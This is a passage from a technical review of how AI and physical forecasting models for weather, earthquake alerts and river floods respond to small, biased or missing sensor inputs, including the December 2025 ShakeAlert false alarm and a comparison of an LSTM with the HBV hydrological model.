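The first stage limits weather forecasting. If errors always doubled once a day, each thousandfold reduction in the starting error would add ten days to the useful forecast, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, and forecasts could be extended without limit. With the butterfly effect, smaller errors grow faster, so each reduction adds less time than the one before. In ICON, a physical weather model, Selz and Craig found that useful forecasts ended after 12 to 13 days however small the starting error was.

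Their first test of an AI model was *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023). They ran five forecasts with Pangu-Weather from slightly different starting states, did the same with ICON, and measured how far the forecasts spread apart:

D = var(u) + var(v)

Here u and v are the eastward and northward winds at a height of about 9 km, and the variance is taken across the five forecasts. The starting differences were a thousandth of the real uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. After three days, D had only tripled in Pangu-Weather and was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON.

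In 2026, Selz and Craig extended the test to six AI models, including Aurora, GraphCast and GenCast. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, small errors did grow quickly at first, but this growth came from numerical noise in the computation and wasn't concentrated where rain was falling. For FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for air flow with a neural network for smaller processes, the fast growth disappeared when the same model ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. Tests of a network's sensitivity to very small errors could therefore measure effects of the hardware instead.

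### Why the fast growth is missing

Selz and Craig attribute the failure mainly to the training data. Networks learn from estimates of past weather whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the differences in this test, so the records contain no examples of how a tiny error grows. Most of the networks also minimise squared or absolute error in training, which favours an average over all the true states that could have produced an uncertain input. That average hardly changes when the input changes slightly, much as training with noise shrinks forecasts towards the mean.

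Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, agree that the data are responsible but think the problem is missing detail. They used the two-scale Lorenz 96 equations, in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. They trained networks with the same design and the same squared-error objective, and varied only how much of the system the training data contained. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals showed no butterfly effect, while those trained on all the variables at short intervals showed something very like it, so training on squared error can't be the main cause of its absence. But the networks trained on all the variables also had errors about seven times larger when forecasting the slow ones.

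They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Small differences grew much faster in the one-hour version, roughly as in ICON, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Lorenz 96 because the one-hour version has to run 24 times for each day of forecast, so its own errors have more chances to build up.

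Their explanation is that networks learn the average effect of small, fast processes on large-scale weather, but not the rapid error growth that those processes cause. They call this a feature for predicting large-scale weather a few days ahead, but a bug for representing the physics of the atmosphere. They also ask whether the missing physics helps to explain why AI models struggle with unprecedented extremes. That question matters most for warnings, but their experiments don't answer it.

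### Which regime real errors fall in

A good defence of the AI models is that real forecasts don't start with tiny errors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) estimates the error in its starting state by repeating its data assimilation with perturbed observations and a perturbed earlier forecast. Selz and Craig used the differences between these runs at full size and at a thousandth of that size. At full size, Pangu-Weather and ICON behaved similarly after the first day, and their maps of where forecasts disagreed after three days had a correlation of 0.56. In the later study, even forecasts that started with tiny differences spread apart about as fast in all the AI models as in ICON from the third day on.

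The butterfly effect becomes dominant only when the starting error falls to about 10 percent of its present average size. Present errors are largest at scales of around 500 km, where they grow directly within large weather systems. Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms operational forecasts. They mention possible exceptions, including heavy thunderstorms over continents and tropical cyclones that are turning into mid-latitude storms. These events are rare, but people need warnings of them.

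One bad thermometer changes the starting state by far less than 10 percent of the total uncertainty. If a physical model were run with and without that thermometer's readings, the two forecasts would probably diverge through the butterfly effect, whereas an AI model would give two nearly identical forecasts. The AI model would look more robust, but its forecast wouldn't necessarily be closer to the real weather, because the other errors in the starting state would remain.

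Because of the missing effect, an agency that relied on the AI models to decide how accurate its sensors should be could also overestimate the value of extremely accurate measurements. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, every reduction in the starting error extends the forecast by the same amount, but in ICON the benefit starts to shrink below the 10 percent level.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four newer AI models, which are designed to produce many different forecasts, with ECMWF's physical model, using 50 forecasts from each. For weather patterns at least 4,000 km wide, the spread of the AI forecasts matched that of the physical model after about 12 hours and then grew at the same rate. Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI models still reproduce the fast early growth of small-scale errors poorly. The evidence for this is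 weaker, because at 400 km three of the four models started with errors that were already as large as they could get, so they could not grow. The fourth, a version of NeuralGCM, started with small errors at that scale, and they did not grow.

### Ensembles that are too narrow

Forecasters estimate the chance of an extreme event with an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. The estimated chance is the share of forecasts above the alarm threshold. This works only if the forecasts spread as widely as the real uncertainty requires. If a model responds too little to its inputs, its forecasts stay too close together.

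Even a moderate shortfall has a large effect on rare events. In the experiment with full-sized starting errors, the variance of Pangu-Weather's forecasts after three days was 1.9 times smaller than ICON's, mostly because the spread shrank during the first day. Suppose, as an invented example, that the average wind forecast is 20 m/s and the correct standard deviation is 5 m/s. With a variance 1.9 times too small, the ensemble's standard deviation is 3.6 m/s. If the winds are normally distributed, the chances are as follows:

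| Alarm threshold | Correct chance | Chance from the narrow ensemble | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 16% | 8% | 2 |
| 30 m/s | 2.3% | 0.3% | 8 |
| 35 m/s | 0.13% | 0.002% | 76 |

At a threshold of 30 m/s, a correct ensemble of 50 forecasts would contain at least one above the threshold about 68 percent of the time. The narrow ensemble would contain none 86 percent of the time, leaving the forecaster with no sign that a damaging storm was possible. Narrow ensembles also overstate the chance of exceeding the threshold when the average forecast is above it. If the average is 35 m/s, the correct chance is 84 percent, but the narrow ensemble gives 92 percent.

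In tests on real extremes, the problem was smaller than this view might suggest. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2025) perturbed the inputs of FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO in four ways to make ensembles of 50 forecasts for the August 2022 floods in Pakistan and heatwave in China. The ensembles were slightly too narrow compared with ECMWF's physical ensemble. For rainfall, the spread was too small at every spatial scale, so a flood network that took its rain from such an ensemble would also understate the uncertainty in its river forecasts.

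Every perturbation method still forecast these extremes better than a single run of the same model. Almeida and colleagues scored how well the ensembles separated extreme days from ordinary ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For extreme heat in China one day ahead, GraphCast scored 0.94, and it significantly outperformed the physical ensemble up to six days ahead. The scores depended much more on the model than on the perturbation method. For extreme rain in Pakistan, GraphCast reached 0.86 at one day, while SFNO stayed below 0.44.

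These results depended partly on tuning. Almeida and colleagues tried perturbations of different sizes and kept those that worked best, instead of using the measured errors of real instruments. Larger perturbations can make up for a model that responds too little, but the spread then no longer shows how sensor errors of the actual size would affect the forecast. Chen and colleagues cite a separate test on Pangu-Weather in which three kinds of perturbation all gave too little uncertainty.

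Combining several AI models may not widen the range of forecasts enough. In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, the tracks from four AI models differed almost as much as those from four operational models, but their intensity forecasts differed less than half as much. Craig and colleagues found that AI models represent the atmosphere in similar ways, so they may also share errors. Agreement among them would then be weak evidence that a storm will be mild.

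A more promising remedy is to train a network to produce the whole range of outcomes. ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, is trained this way, and it predicted both the Pakistani rain and the Chinese heat significantly better than ECMWF's physical ensemble up to at least five days ahead. Perturbing the inputs of an ordinary network can widen its range, but it won't correct an average that is too low. In the wind example, if the average forecast is also 2 m/s too low, the estimated chance of exceeding 30 m/s falls from 0.3 to 0.05 percent. FourCastNetv2 had this problem with Florence, and its forecast storm stayed too weak however much noise Lizerbram and colleagues added.

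## The view that biased and faulty instruments matter more than random noise

FourCastNetv2 still predicted Hurricane Florence's track roughly correctly with 10 percent random noise in its input, but its forecasts failed when all the readings of each variable shifted the same way. People who see faulty instruments as the main danger would expect this. Independent, normally distributed noise is the easiest error to tolerate, because it largely cancels across sensors and almost never produces a big mistake. A loose cable can make a river gauge read 1 m wrong at any time. If the gauge's random error has a standard deviation of 5 cm, that reading is 20 standard deviations from the truth, and no practical simulation of the noise will include one like it.

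Instruments also tend to fail during the events they are meant to measure. Suppose a gauge is out of service 1 percent of the time, but 30 percent of the time during major floods, because floods carry gauges away and cut their power. A test that removes 1 percent of readings at random will show almost no effect on the warnings, even though the gauge is missing nearly a third of the time during major floods. Earthquake warning systems have had similar trouble. In *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*, McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025) list late-arriving seismic data among the reasons ShakeAlert did badly in the Ridgecrest earthquakes of July 2019, its first large ones. In the magnitude 6.4 earthquake, places with strong shaking got no significant warning.

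### The false alarm of 4 December 2025

At 8:07 a.m. Pacific time on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Its automatic summary placed the epicentre 23 km east of the city and predicted that moderate shaking would arrive there in about 7 seconds (ShakeAlert, 2025). Phones sounded in the San Francisco Bay Area, the Sacramento area and eastern California, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, California*. The alerts went out through the government's Wireless Emergency Alerts, the MyShake app and the phones' own operating systems. Staff on watch checked the data and removed the event from the web after the alerts had gone out.

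That morning, USGS officials said at least four stations had detected ground motion. In KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*, one official said this was the system's first complete false alert of the kind. The system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019.

The explanation changed after engineers looked at the data. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (13 January 2026) attributes four of five false readings from seismometers near the California–Nevada border to equipment faults. Three came from a malfunction in communications between Reno and the data processing centres, and the fourth came from a faulty seismometer. The fifth seismometer stood in a built-up area and picked up local noise, which is common at such stations but rarely strong enough to matter.

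Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, had already said a faulty power system at one station played a part. Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley laboratory that helps run ShakeAlert, said the malfunctioning station had caused data transmission problems and that the system should have discarded the bad data. Both statements appear in The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025).

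ShakeAlert's description of its algorithms lists the checks that such signals have to pass. A program called EPIC, which looks for the first P waves, requires triggers from at least four stations and from 40 percent of the stations nearby. A second program, FinDer, requires at least four neighbouring stations to exceed a set acceleration. USGS's account doesn't name the program that raised the alarm, but EPIC almost always makes the first detection. Under either rule, the faulty communications supplied three of the four stations needed. Five triggers also satisfy EPIC's 40 percent rule if there are no more than 12 stations nearby, so up to seven nearby stations without triggers would not have stopped the alert.

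As a further safeguard, ShakeAlert sends alerts no farther than 100 km for the first five seconds, which leaves time to correct a bad first estimate with later data. On 4 December the estimate stayed at magnitude 5.9, so ShakeAlert then sent the alerts to the full area.

None of these programs is a neural network. EPIC estimates magnitude from the size of the P waves with a formula, FinDer matches the pattern of shaking to precomputed templates, and a third program, GFAST-PGD, applies a formula to satellite positioning data. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists the false alarm as *Incident 1303*. The failure was in the sensors, the communications and conventional software, and a neural network used in place of these programs would have received the same bad signals.

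A network might have rejected some of them. *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier* (Lux, Henson and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate version of EPIC, running in real time since April 2023, that uses the classifier Meier and colleagues trained on nuisance signals, including some from faulty instruments. An earlier abstract, *An EPIC Machine Learning Implementation*, also expresses the hope that a good classifier would let the system detect earthquakes with fewer than four stations. The December alarm is a reason for caution, because if a broken link distorts three stations' data in the same way, a classifier that mistakes one station's data for an earthquake will probably mistake all three.

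Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations after the alarm. In January, USGS was working on changes to how the software recognises and processes false triggers, while keeping alerts very fast. *APPLES-to-APPLES* (Cochran, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes a test platform where engineers can try out such changes by replaying anomalous signals and real and simulated earthquakes. *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (SFist, 2026) reports that automatic detection in another part of the USGS system published several nonexistent earthquakes in Northern California one night in March 2026. Their reported magnitudes, 3.2 to 3.8, were too low to set off phones.

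### Networks with missing and corrupted data

Tests on neural networks give this view only partial support. When Xia and colleagues added outliers to 10 percent of their water quality network's inputs, the median loss of accuracy was 19.2 percent for carbon dioxide but under 2 percent for temperature, dissolved oxygen and calcium. The harm from random noise also varied, and in both tests the network lost the least accuracy on the quantities it already predicted well. Improving a network's ordinary accuracy may therefore also make it more robust to these errors.

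The damage was far greater when Xia and colleagues put the outliers into the water quality measurements, the values the network has to predict. For 18 of the 20 quantities, accuracy fell by more than 50 percent in most basins, and high accuracy without the added outliers no longer gave any protection. They conclude that outlier detection and sensor calibration should come before training. A flood network has the same weakness, because the river gauge supplies both its inputs and the levels it learns to predict. If the gauge reads 20 cm low for years, the network learns to forecast 20 cm low, and its test scores stay excellent because the test data come from the same gauge.

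Missing readings can do little harm. The weather network in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) uses readings from surface stations along with other observations. Withholding a random 30 percent of the stations after training barely changed its errors. Withholding 50 percent increased them modestly over 18 hours, but the network still clearly outperformed HRRR, a US physical weather model.

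A network can do much worse if it has few sensors and was never trained with any missing. *Spatiotemporal Reconstruction of Global Radiation from Sparse Sensor Sequences* (2025) tested a network that reconstructs a worldwide map of radiation from twelve monitors. Its average error was 0.096 percent with all twelve working. With any one missing, the median error was 0.32 percent, more than three times as large, though still small. With eleven missing, the error was around 3 percent, slightly worse than using the long-term average. The monitors mostly record the same underlying signal, so one of them might well contain enough information for a better map, but the network had trained only with all twelve and relied on some more than others.

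Tong and colleagues trained three versions of their Chicago flood network. The depth error was 10.63 percent with all six river gauges, 10.67 percent with only the four on the main river, and 11.15 percent when the two tributary gauges dropped out together half the time. Intermittent readings from the tributary gauges were therefore worse than none, probably because the network relied on them and then received stale values. The software filled each gap with the reading nearest in time, which could come from after the gap. A live system wouldn't have that later reading, so real outages might do more harm.

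Even so, the outages did less harm than the mildest random noise Tong and colleagues tested, which produced an error of 11.77 percent. The comparison is unequal because that noise affected every gauge and all the rainfall data, but it counts against any claim that faults always matter more than noise. The basin-wide average also hides local errors. It hardly changed without the tributary gauges, although results on the tributaries themselves were mixed.

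In most of these tests, the software is told which readings are missing. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) calls this declared sensor failure and gives the network a list of the failed sensors along with the data. ShakeAlert had no such list in December. Plausible but wrong readings are harder to handle than missing ones, and the defences below mostly try to identify wrong readings so that they can be treated as missing.

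### Range and rate checks

A range check rejects readings outside possible limits, and a rate check rejects readings that differ too much from the previous one. Together they catch most spikes and misplaced decimal points. They don't catch a stuck gauge, because its reading is still a possible level and doesn't change. Software can flag a reading that hasn't changed for many hours, but in a dry season a river's actual level may hardly change for days. Range and rate checks also miss drift. A gauge that drifts by 1 cm a week changes by 0.06 mm an hour, which is far below any usable limit, but it is half a metre wrong after a year.

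A rate check can also cause a missed event. Suppose the limit is 15 cm an hour and a flood raises the river by 20 cm an hour, which is about the average rate on the Pineios if its rise in April took a full day. The software rejects the first reading. An hour later the river is 40 cm above the last accepted level, and the limit for two hours is 30 cm, so the software rejects that reading too, and it keeps rejecting readings until the rise slows down. If it fills the gap with the last accepted level, the network receives a constant river level during that time.

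It is safer to keep the suspicious reading and attach a warning flag. Another check can then decide whether the reading is real.

### Comparison with neighbouring sensors

The usual next step is to estimate each reading from the sensors around it and look at the difference:

r = x − x̂

Here x is the reading and x̂ is the estimate from its neighbours. A common rule flags the sensor when r is more than three times its normal spread.

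This check can catch drift if it has enough time. Suppose r normally has a standard deviation of 5 cm from hour to hour and the gauge develops a bias of 2 cm. The bias can't be seen in any single reading. Over a week, the average of 168 hourly differences has a standard deviation of only 5/√168 ≈ 0.4 cm, so the bias is about five standard deviations and easy to see. Real differences between gauges often last for hours or days, so detection takes longer than this. A river service can usually wait that long. An earthquake system can run the check on background noise between earthquakes, but not on the signal that is about to set off an alert.

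A cloudburst over a single rain gauge looks like a fault in that gauge. If one gauge records 60 mm in an hour and its neighbours record 5 mm, a strict comparison between gauges will discard the only measurement of the storm that is about to cause a flash flood. Putting gauges closer together helps, since a real storm is then more likely to reach two of them.

Errors that all the neighbours share leave r unchanged, no matter how many gauges there are. Detecting them takes a different kind of instrument, such as weather radar for rain gauges. In the larger Ridgecrest earthquake, seismic data reached their processing centre late, but satellite positioning data arrived without unusual delays. ShakeAlert now uses both kinds of data. But GFAST-PGD, the program that uses the satellite data, can't start until a seismic program has detected an earthquake, and it contributes only at magnitude 7 and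 above. It therefore protects against late seismic data only in very large earthquakes, and it can't prevent a false report of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake.

### Agreement among stations

Requiring several stations to agree is extremely effective when their faults are independent. For example, if each station triggered falsely in one minute out of every 1,000, four particular stations would all do so in the same minute about once in 1.9 million years.

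Suppose three of the four stations share a communications link, and that about once every two years the link produces false triggers at all three for one minute. A false alarm then requires only one ordinary false trigger at the fourth station during that minute, which shortens the average interval between false alarms to about 2,000 years. A network of fifty such groups would have a false alarm about every 40 years. If each link fault lasts an hour, the fourth station has 60 chances to trigger instead of one, and the network's interval falls to about eight months.

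Engineers can therefore gain a lot by detecting a bad link quickly and cutting it off. They can also give all the stations that share a link, power supply or data centre a single vote. The five stations of 4 December would then have had three votes, and the alert would have failed a four-vote rule. Grouping stations this way would delay alerts for real earthquakes in places like western Nevada if the nearest stations all send their data through Reno, because the system would have to wait for the waves to reach stations on other links.

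### Random removal of inputs in training

Engineers can also prepare a network for lost sensors by removing some of its inputs at random during training. A simple example shows why this works. Suppose two gauges always agree, each reading is expressed as a distance from its average, and the software replaces a missing reading with 0. The network's output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

As with the two rain gauges earlier, any weights that add up to 1 fit the complete records, even 5 and −4. If the gauge with the weight of −4 then fails, the prediction is five times as far from the average as it should be. Something similar may have happened with the radiation monitors.

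Now remove each gauge from each training example with probability q, independently of the other. The average squared error is smallest when

w₁ + (1 − q)w₂ = 1

and when the same equation holds with the gauges swapped. The only solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 − q), so weights like 5 and −4 are no longer possible. The drawback is that the two weights now add up to more than 1. With q = 0.1, the prediction is 5 percent too far from the average when both gauges are working. With q = 0.5, it is 33 percent too far.

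*GeoMAE* (2025) likewise warns that, in real networks, filling extra gaps with zeros is suitable only when few values are missing and the missing rate is the same in training and in use. One remedy is to give the network a second set of inputs, called a mask, with a 1 for each reading present and a 0 for each one missing. With two gauges, a flexible network can then learn to weight each by one half when both work and to rely fully on one when the other is missing.

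Removing sensors independently at random during training doesn't prepare a network for a power cut, which takes out a whole block of neighbouring stations. If each station has a 50% chance of being removed, a given group of ten neighbours will all be missing only about once in 1,000 times. Training should therefore remove whole blocks as well. Removing sensors also doesn't prepare the network for a sensor that still reports but gives wrong readings, because the mask marks that sensor as present.

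### Abstaining when the data are bad

A system can also withhold its normal forecast when its inputs look unreliable. Abdykadyrov, Alipuly and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Validation of a Quality-Controlled, Waveform-Centered AI Framework with Optional Multi-Sensor Support*, built this into a neural network system for detecting earthquakes around Almaty, Kazakhstan. After the network produces a result, a separate stage checks how confident the network is, whether the result stays the same when the input changes slightly, whether it is physically plausible and whether the stations agree. The system then accepts, flags or rejects the result.

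On recordings from seven stations, the system found 93.2 percent of earthquakes, and 94.1 percent of its detections were correct. When Abdykadyrov and colleagues added strong noise, its F1 score, which combines those two figures, fell from 0.936 to 0.846. The data included only 219 earthquakes, and each recording was centred on the known arrival of a P wave, so the test was much easier than monitoring a continuous signal. The researchers also warn that added noise can't fully reproduce the complexity of real seismic noise.

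A bad result can pass each of these checks. A prediction can stay the same under small changes because the network's output doesn't depend on its inputs, as with the magnitude network that returned about 6.5 for pure noise. Aurora's forecast from a picture of a cat would look physically plausible. Stations that share a fault can agree on a wrong measurement.

A more direct method is to run the forecast again without each group of sensors that could fail together. If the river forecast is 5.2 m with all gauges and 4.1 m without the three that share a radio link, and the alarm threshold is 5.0 m, then the warning depends entirely on that link and somebody should check it. This requires one extra run per group, which takes little compute for a neural network. The method works only if the network can forecast sensibly without those sensors, which requires the training described above.

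Abstaining also requires a substitute forecast, because people who receive no message will assume there is no danger, and the abstention can become a missed event. *Physics-guided Emulators Reveal Resilience and Fragility under Operational Latencies and Outages* (Dubey, Ghosh and Bhatia, 2025) describes five versions of an LSTM that imitates the Global Flood Awareness System, a flood forecasting service. They range from a version for complete records and weather forecasts to versions for delayed and missing data. A flood service could switch between them when a data feed stops.

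### The cost in lead time

Checking sensor data takes time, and earthquake warning systems have only seconds. McGuire and colleagues estimate that people need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, cover and hold on, and most alerts take between half a second and 5 seconds to reach a phone. The December alert gave Carson City about 7 seconds. ShakeAlert's sensors are about 20 km apart, according to its chief scientist in FOX 10 Phoenix's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025), and P waves cover that distance in roughly 3 seconds. If the system had waited for one more station, a real earthquake there would have left the city with about 4 seconds, not counting any delay in delivery, which is too little time for most people to protect themselves.

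ShakeAlert's developers have already faced this trade-off. They first tuned the system mainly to match the catalogue of small and moderate earthquakes, which produced a very low false alarm rate and allowed public alerts to begin in 2019. After the Ridgecrest earthquakes, they gave speed in large earthquakes more priority. EPIC now gives most weight to the stations with the longest recordings, so one or two of the first four can dominate the magnitude estimate. The estimate grows faster in a large earthquake, but it is more sensitive to a single station with an unusually strong signal, and in tests its peak tends to be too high.

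Some seismologists accept unnecessary alerts. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, set off phones in Reno, more than 180 miles away, because the first estimate was too large. In *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026), Rowe, whose laboratory had helped to trace the December fault, said that an unnecessary alert was preferable to missing a meaningful one. This is reasonable for an individual, who loses a few seconds taking cover, but less obviously right for automatic systems that stop trains, or for a public that may start to ignore the alerts.

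The 100 km pause is a good compromise because it delays only the people who have time to spare. Strong shaking takes about 30 seconds to travel 100 km. If the first alert goes out 5 seconds after the earthquake starts, someone 100 km away has about 25 seconds of warning, or 20 with the pause. In 2023, the first estimate for a magnitude 5.5 earthquake near Prattville, California, was 6.4. The estimate fell to 5.5 within five seconds, and the pause kept an unnecessary emergency alert from reaching Sacramento.

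River forecasters usually have time for much stricter checks. At Hathidah, where the lead time is 22 hours, an hour spent phoning the person who reads the gauge takes less than 5 percent of it. In a small, steep catchment with two hours of lead time, the same call takes half. A comparison with neighbouring gauges is also most likely to reject a sudden local storm. A flood service there could send a low-level notice at once and confirm or cancel it after checking. Google's Android earthquake alerts already have two levels, a silent notification where people may feel weak shaking and a loud alarm where stronger shaking is predicted, but the level does not depend on how far the sensors can be trusted.

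## Whether physical models are safer under the same input errors

Many forecasters expect a physical model to handle bad data more safely than a neural network, because equations such as conservation of mass limit what it can predict. Suppose a rain gauge reads 10 mm too high over a catchment of 100 square kilometres. A model that conserves mass then receives a million cubic metres of water that never fell. It can send that water down the river, store it or evaporate it, but the error in the volume of river water can't exceed the error in the volume of rain. A neural network has no such limit, so a small change in its inputs could in principle produce an absurd forecast.

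Conserving mass limits a physical model's errors less than it seems to, because it does not remove false water that has already entered the model. If rainfall reads 0.2 mm too high every day for three months, a model may have up to 18 mm of false water in its soil when a storm arrives, and much of it could run off in a day. Physical models are also not always less sensitive to input errors, since physical weather models amplify tiny errors that AI models hardly respond to.

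### An LSTM and HBV on 1,347 German catchments

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) tests the belief directly by comparing an LSTM with HBV, a widely used physical model. HBV treats a catchment as five connected stores of water: snow, meltwater held in the snow, soil moisture, and upper and lower groundwater. Each day it takes in rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation (the amount that would evaporate if water were unlimited), moves water between the stores and calculates the river's flow. Two of its rules are

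snowmelt = k × (T − T₀), when the temperature T is above T₀

share of incoming water that passes through the soil = (soil moisture / soil capacity)ⁿ

HBV also depends on past records, though far less than a network does, because calibration uses them to set 14 numbers like k and n for each catchment. A single LSTM covers all the catchments and receives the same three weather inputs as HBV, plus 16 learned numbers that identify the catchment.

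The researchers changed every weather input on every day by the same amount, ε:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∂J/∂x)

J is the squared error of the predicted flow. The sign is +1 or −1, so each input moves up or down by ε, whichever makes the prediction worse. In the main test, ε was 0.2, or 0.2 mm a day for rainfall and evaporation and 0.2 °C for temperature. The researchers calculated the worst changes separately for each model and reset any negative rainfall or evaporation to zero.

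They scored the predictions with the Kling–Gupta efficiency:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²)

Here r is the correlation between predicted and observed flow, α is the ratio of their standard deviations, and β is the ratio of their averages. A perfect prediction scores 1. A prediction that is 10 percent too high every day scores 1 − √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.86.

| | LSTM | HBV |
|---|---|---|
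| Median KGE with the original inputs | 0.833 | 0.681 |
| Median KGE with the worst-case changes | 0.728 | 0.517 |
| Median drop per catchment | 0.082 | 0.156 |
| Median drop where KGE was originally 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| Median drop where KGE was originally 0 to 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.220 |

HBV lost more accuracy than the LSTM, and the LSTM's median score with worst-case errors was still higher than HBV's with none. Catchments with low original scores tended to lose more, and HBV had more of them, but HBV still lost more in every group when the researchers compared catchments with similar original scores. Catastrophic failures were rare for both models, but the changes in flow were often larger than the changes in the inputs. At the Mehle gauge, which has a fairly typical catchment, some of HBV's daily flows changed by more than 1 mm (as a depth of water over the catchment) and some of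 the LSTM's by more than 0.5 mm.

KGE fell almost in proportion to ε, which the researchers varied from 0 to 0.5. For each extra 0.1, the median loss was about 0.05 for the LSTM and 0.075 for HBV. Small changes rarely push either model across one of its thresholds, such as HBV's melting temperature. In the LSTM's output layers at Mehle, typically fewer than 3 percent of the ReLU units switched on or off. The straight-line formula for sensor error should therefore work well for both models in this range. When the researchers tried a more elaborate search for harmful errors on several catchments, they found hardly anything worse.

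The researchers also tried 100 random patterns of increases and decreases at Mehle, and the predicted flow again changed nearly in proportion to ε in both models. This suggests that both models respond smoothly in most directions. Because random errors largely cancel, they should still do less harm than worst-case ones.

### What the German test leaves out

A change of 0.2 mm a day is far below the real error in the rainfall data, which averages 1 to 2 mm a day according to the study. The temperature change is more realistic because the temperature data have a typical error of about 0.6 °C and a bias of 0.2 °C.

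The main test changes rainfall by only 0.2 mm a day, so it reveals more about ordinary and low flows than about floods. A gauge that reads 10 percent low in a 60 mm storm misses 6 mm, which is 30 times that change. In a dry fortnight, however, 0.2 mm a day may be a large share of the water entering the soil. Squared error increased most in dry catchments, with a rank correlation between dryness and the increase in error of 0.76 for HBV and 0.69 for the LSTM. In these catchments, extra rain may produce no runoff until the ground is wet enough and then a sudden rise, which is hard for both kinds of model to predict.

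The scores also cover ten years of daily flow, and a flood lasts only a few days, so a score can barely change while flood predictions get much worse. *Hapi* (2026), which presents a neural network for river forecasts across the United States, gives an example. With the strongest rainfall noise in its test, the network's Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency for forecasts two days ahead fell only from 0.990 to 0.987. Its F1 score for 100-year floods, which penalises both missed floods and false alarms, fell from 0.269 to 0.039. At half that noise level, the F1 score fell by 38 percent for 100-year floods but by only 4 percent for floods that recur about every 1.5 years. The German study has no comparable test of alarms and leaves the effect on flood warnings to future work.

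The LSTM's lower sensitivity could also be a weakness. An LSTM has a maximum possible output, and the German study notes that this is often below the highest flow in the training data. Near that maximum, the network would barely respond to errors in the rainfall data or to real changes in rainfall. The LSTM's high KGE makes this unlikely for everyday flows, since a network that ignored the weather would score badly, but it doesn't rule out the problem for record floods. The researchers say they can't tell whether either model's sensitivity is desirable or a flaw, because nobody knows how the real catchments would respond to the same changes.

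The comparison wasn't quite even, either, because the HBV settings had already been calibrated on 1970 to 1999, while the LSTM trained on 1981 to 2010, closer to the test period of 2011 to 2020. This may explain some of the difference in accuracy, but probably less of the difference in sensitivity. HBV is also only one physical model. The result is good evidence against the general claim that physical equations make a model steadier, but weak evidence that an LSTM would give safer flood warnings.

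### Whether the forecast moves in the right direction

A forecast can change by a reasonable amount but in the wrong direction. Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* by changing one input at a time where hydrologists know whether the flow should rise or fall. They compared HBV and another physical model, GR4neige, with an LSTM trained on 671 US river basins. They chose 12 basins where all three models matched past flows well. Four were low and warm, four were very high and cold, and four were in between.

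All three models predicted that a river would carry more water with 10 percent more rain, as it should. In the warm basins, they also predicted increases of very similar size. In the cold basins, the LSTM responded less than the physical models, and Reichert and colleagues couldn't tell which response was closer to the truth. The agreement that more rain means more water is encouraging for flood forecasting, where rain is usually the most important weather input, but other networks may not respond this way. The German study cites earlier work in which some machine-learning models predicted smaller floods when the rain increased.

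The LSTM did worst on temperature. If the air is 1 °C warmer and the rain stays the same, a river in a warm basin should carry less water because more evaporates. Both physical models predicted this decrease, apart from brief shifts in the timing of peaks, but the LSTM often predicted an increase, especially during floods. This is probably because its training data included mountain basins, where a warmer day melts snow and raises the river, and it applied some of that pattern to places with no snow.

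Retraining supports this explanation. When Reichert and colleagues trained the LSTM only on basins with an average elevation below 300 m, it mostly predicted a decrease, so more training data had made the response worse, at least for these basins. Removing elevation and climate statistics from its inputs didn't solve the problem. All these versions fitted past flows very well, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the fault.

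Unlike real warming, a thermometer that reads 1 °C too high doesn't change the river, so any change it causes in the forecast is an error. Knowing the direction of that error is still useful. An engineer who discovers that a thermometer in a warm basin reads high can conclude that HBV's forecast is probably too low, and be more cautious if it is just under the alarm threshold. The same fault could raise or lower the forecast from the LSTM trained on all the basins.

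Physical models fail tests of this kind too. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 37 tests of whether river models conserve mass, energy and momentum. In 18 of them, the software runs a model two or more times on the same case and compares the runs. For example, warmer air over the same rain must reduce runoff, and a storm must not change the flow on the days before it. These comparisons also expose models that ignore one of their inputs, since such models can pass any test based on a single run.

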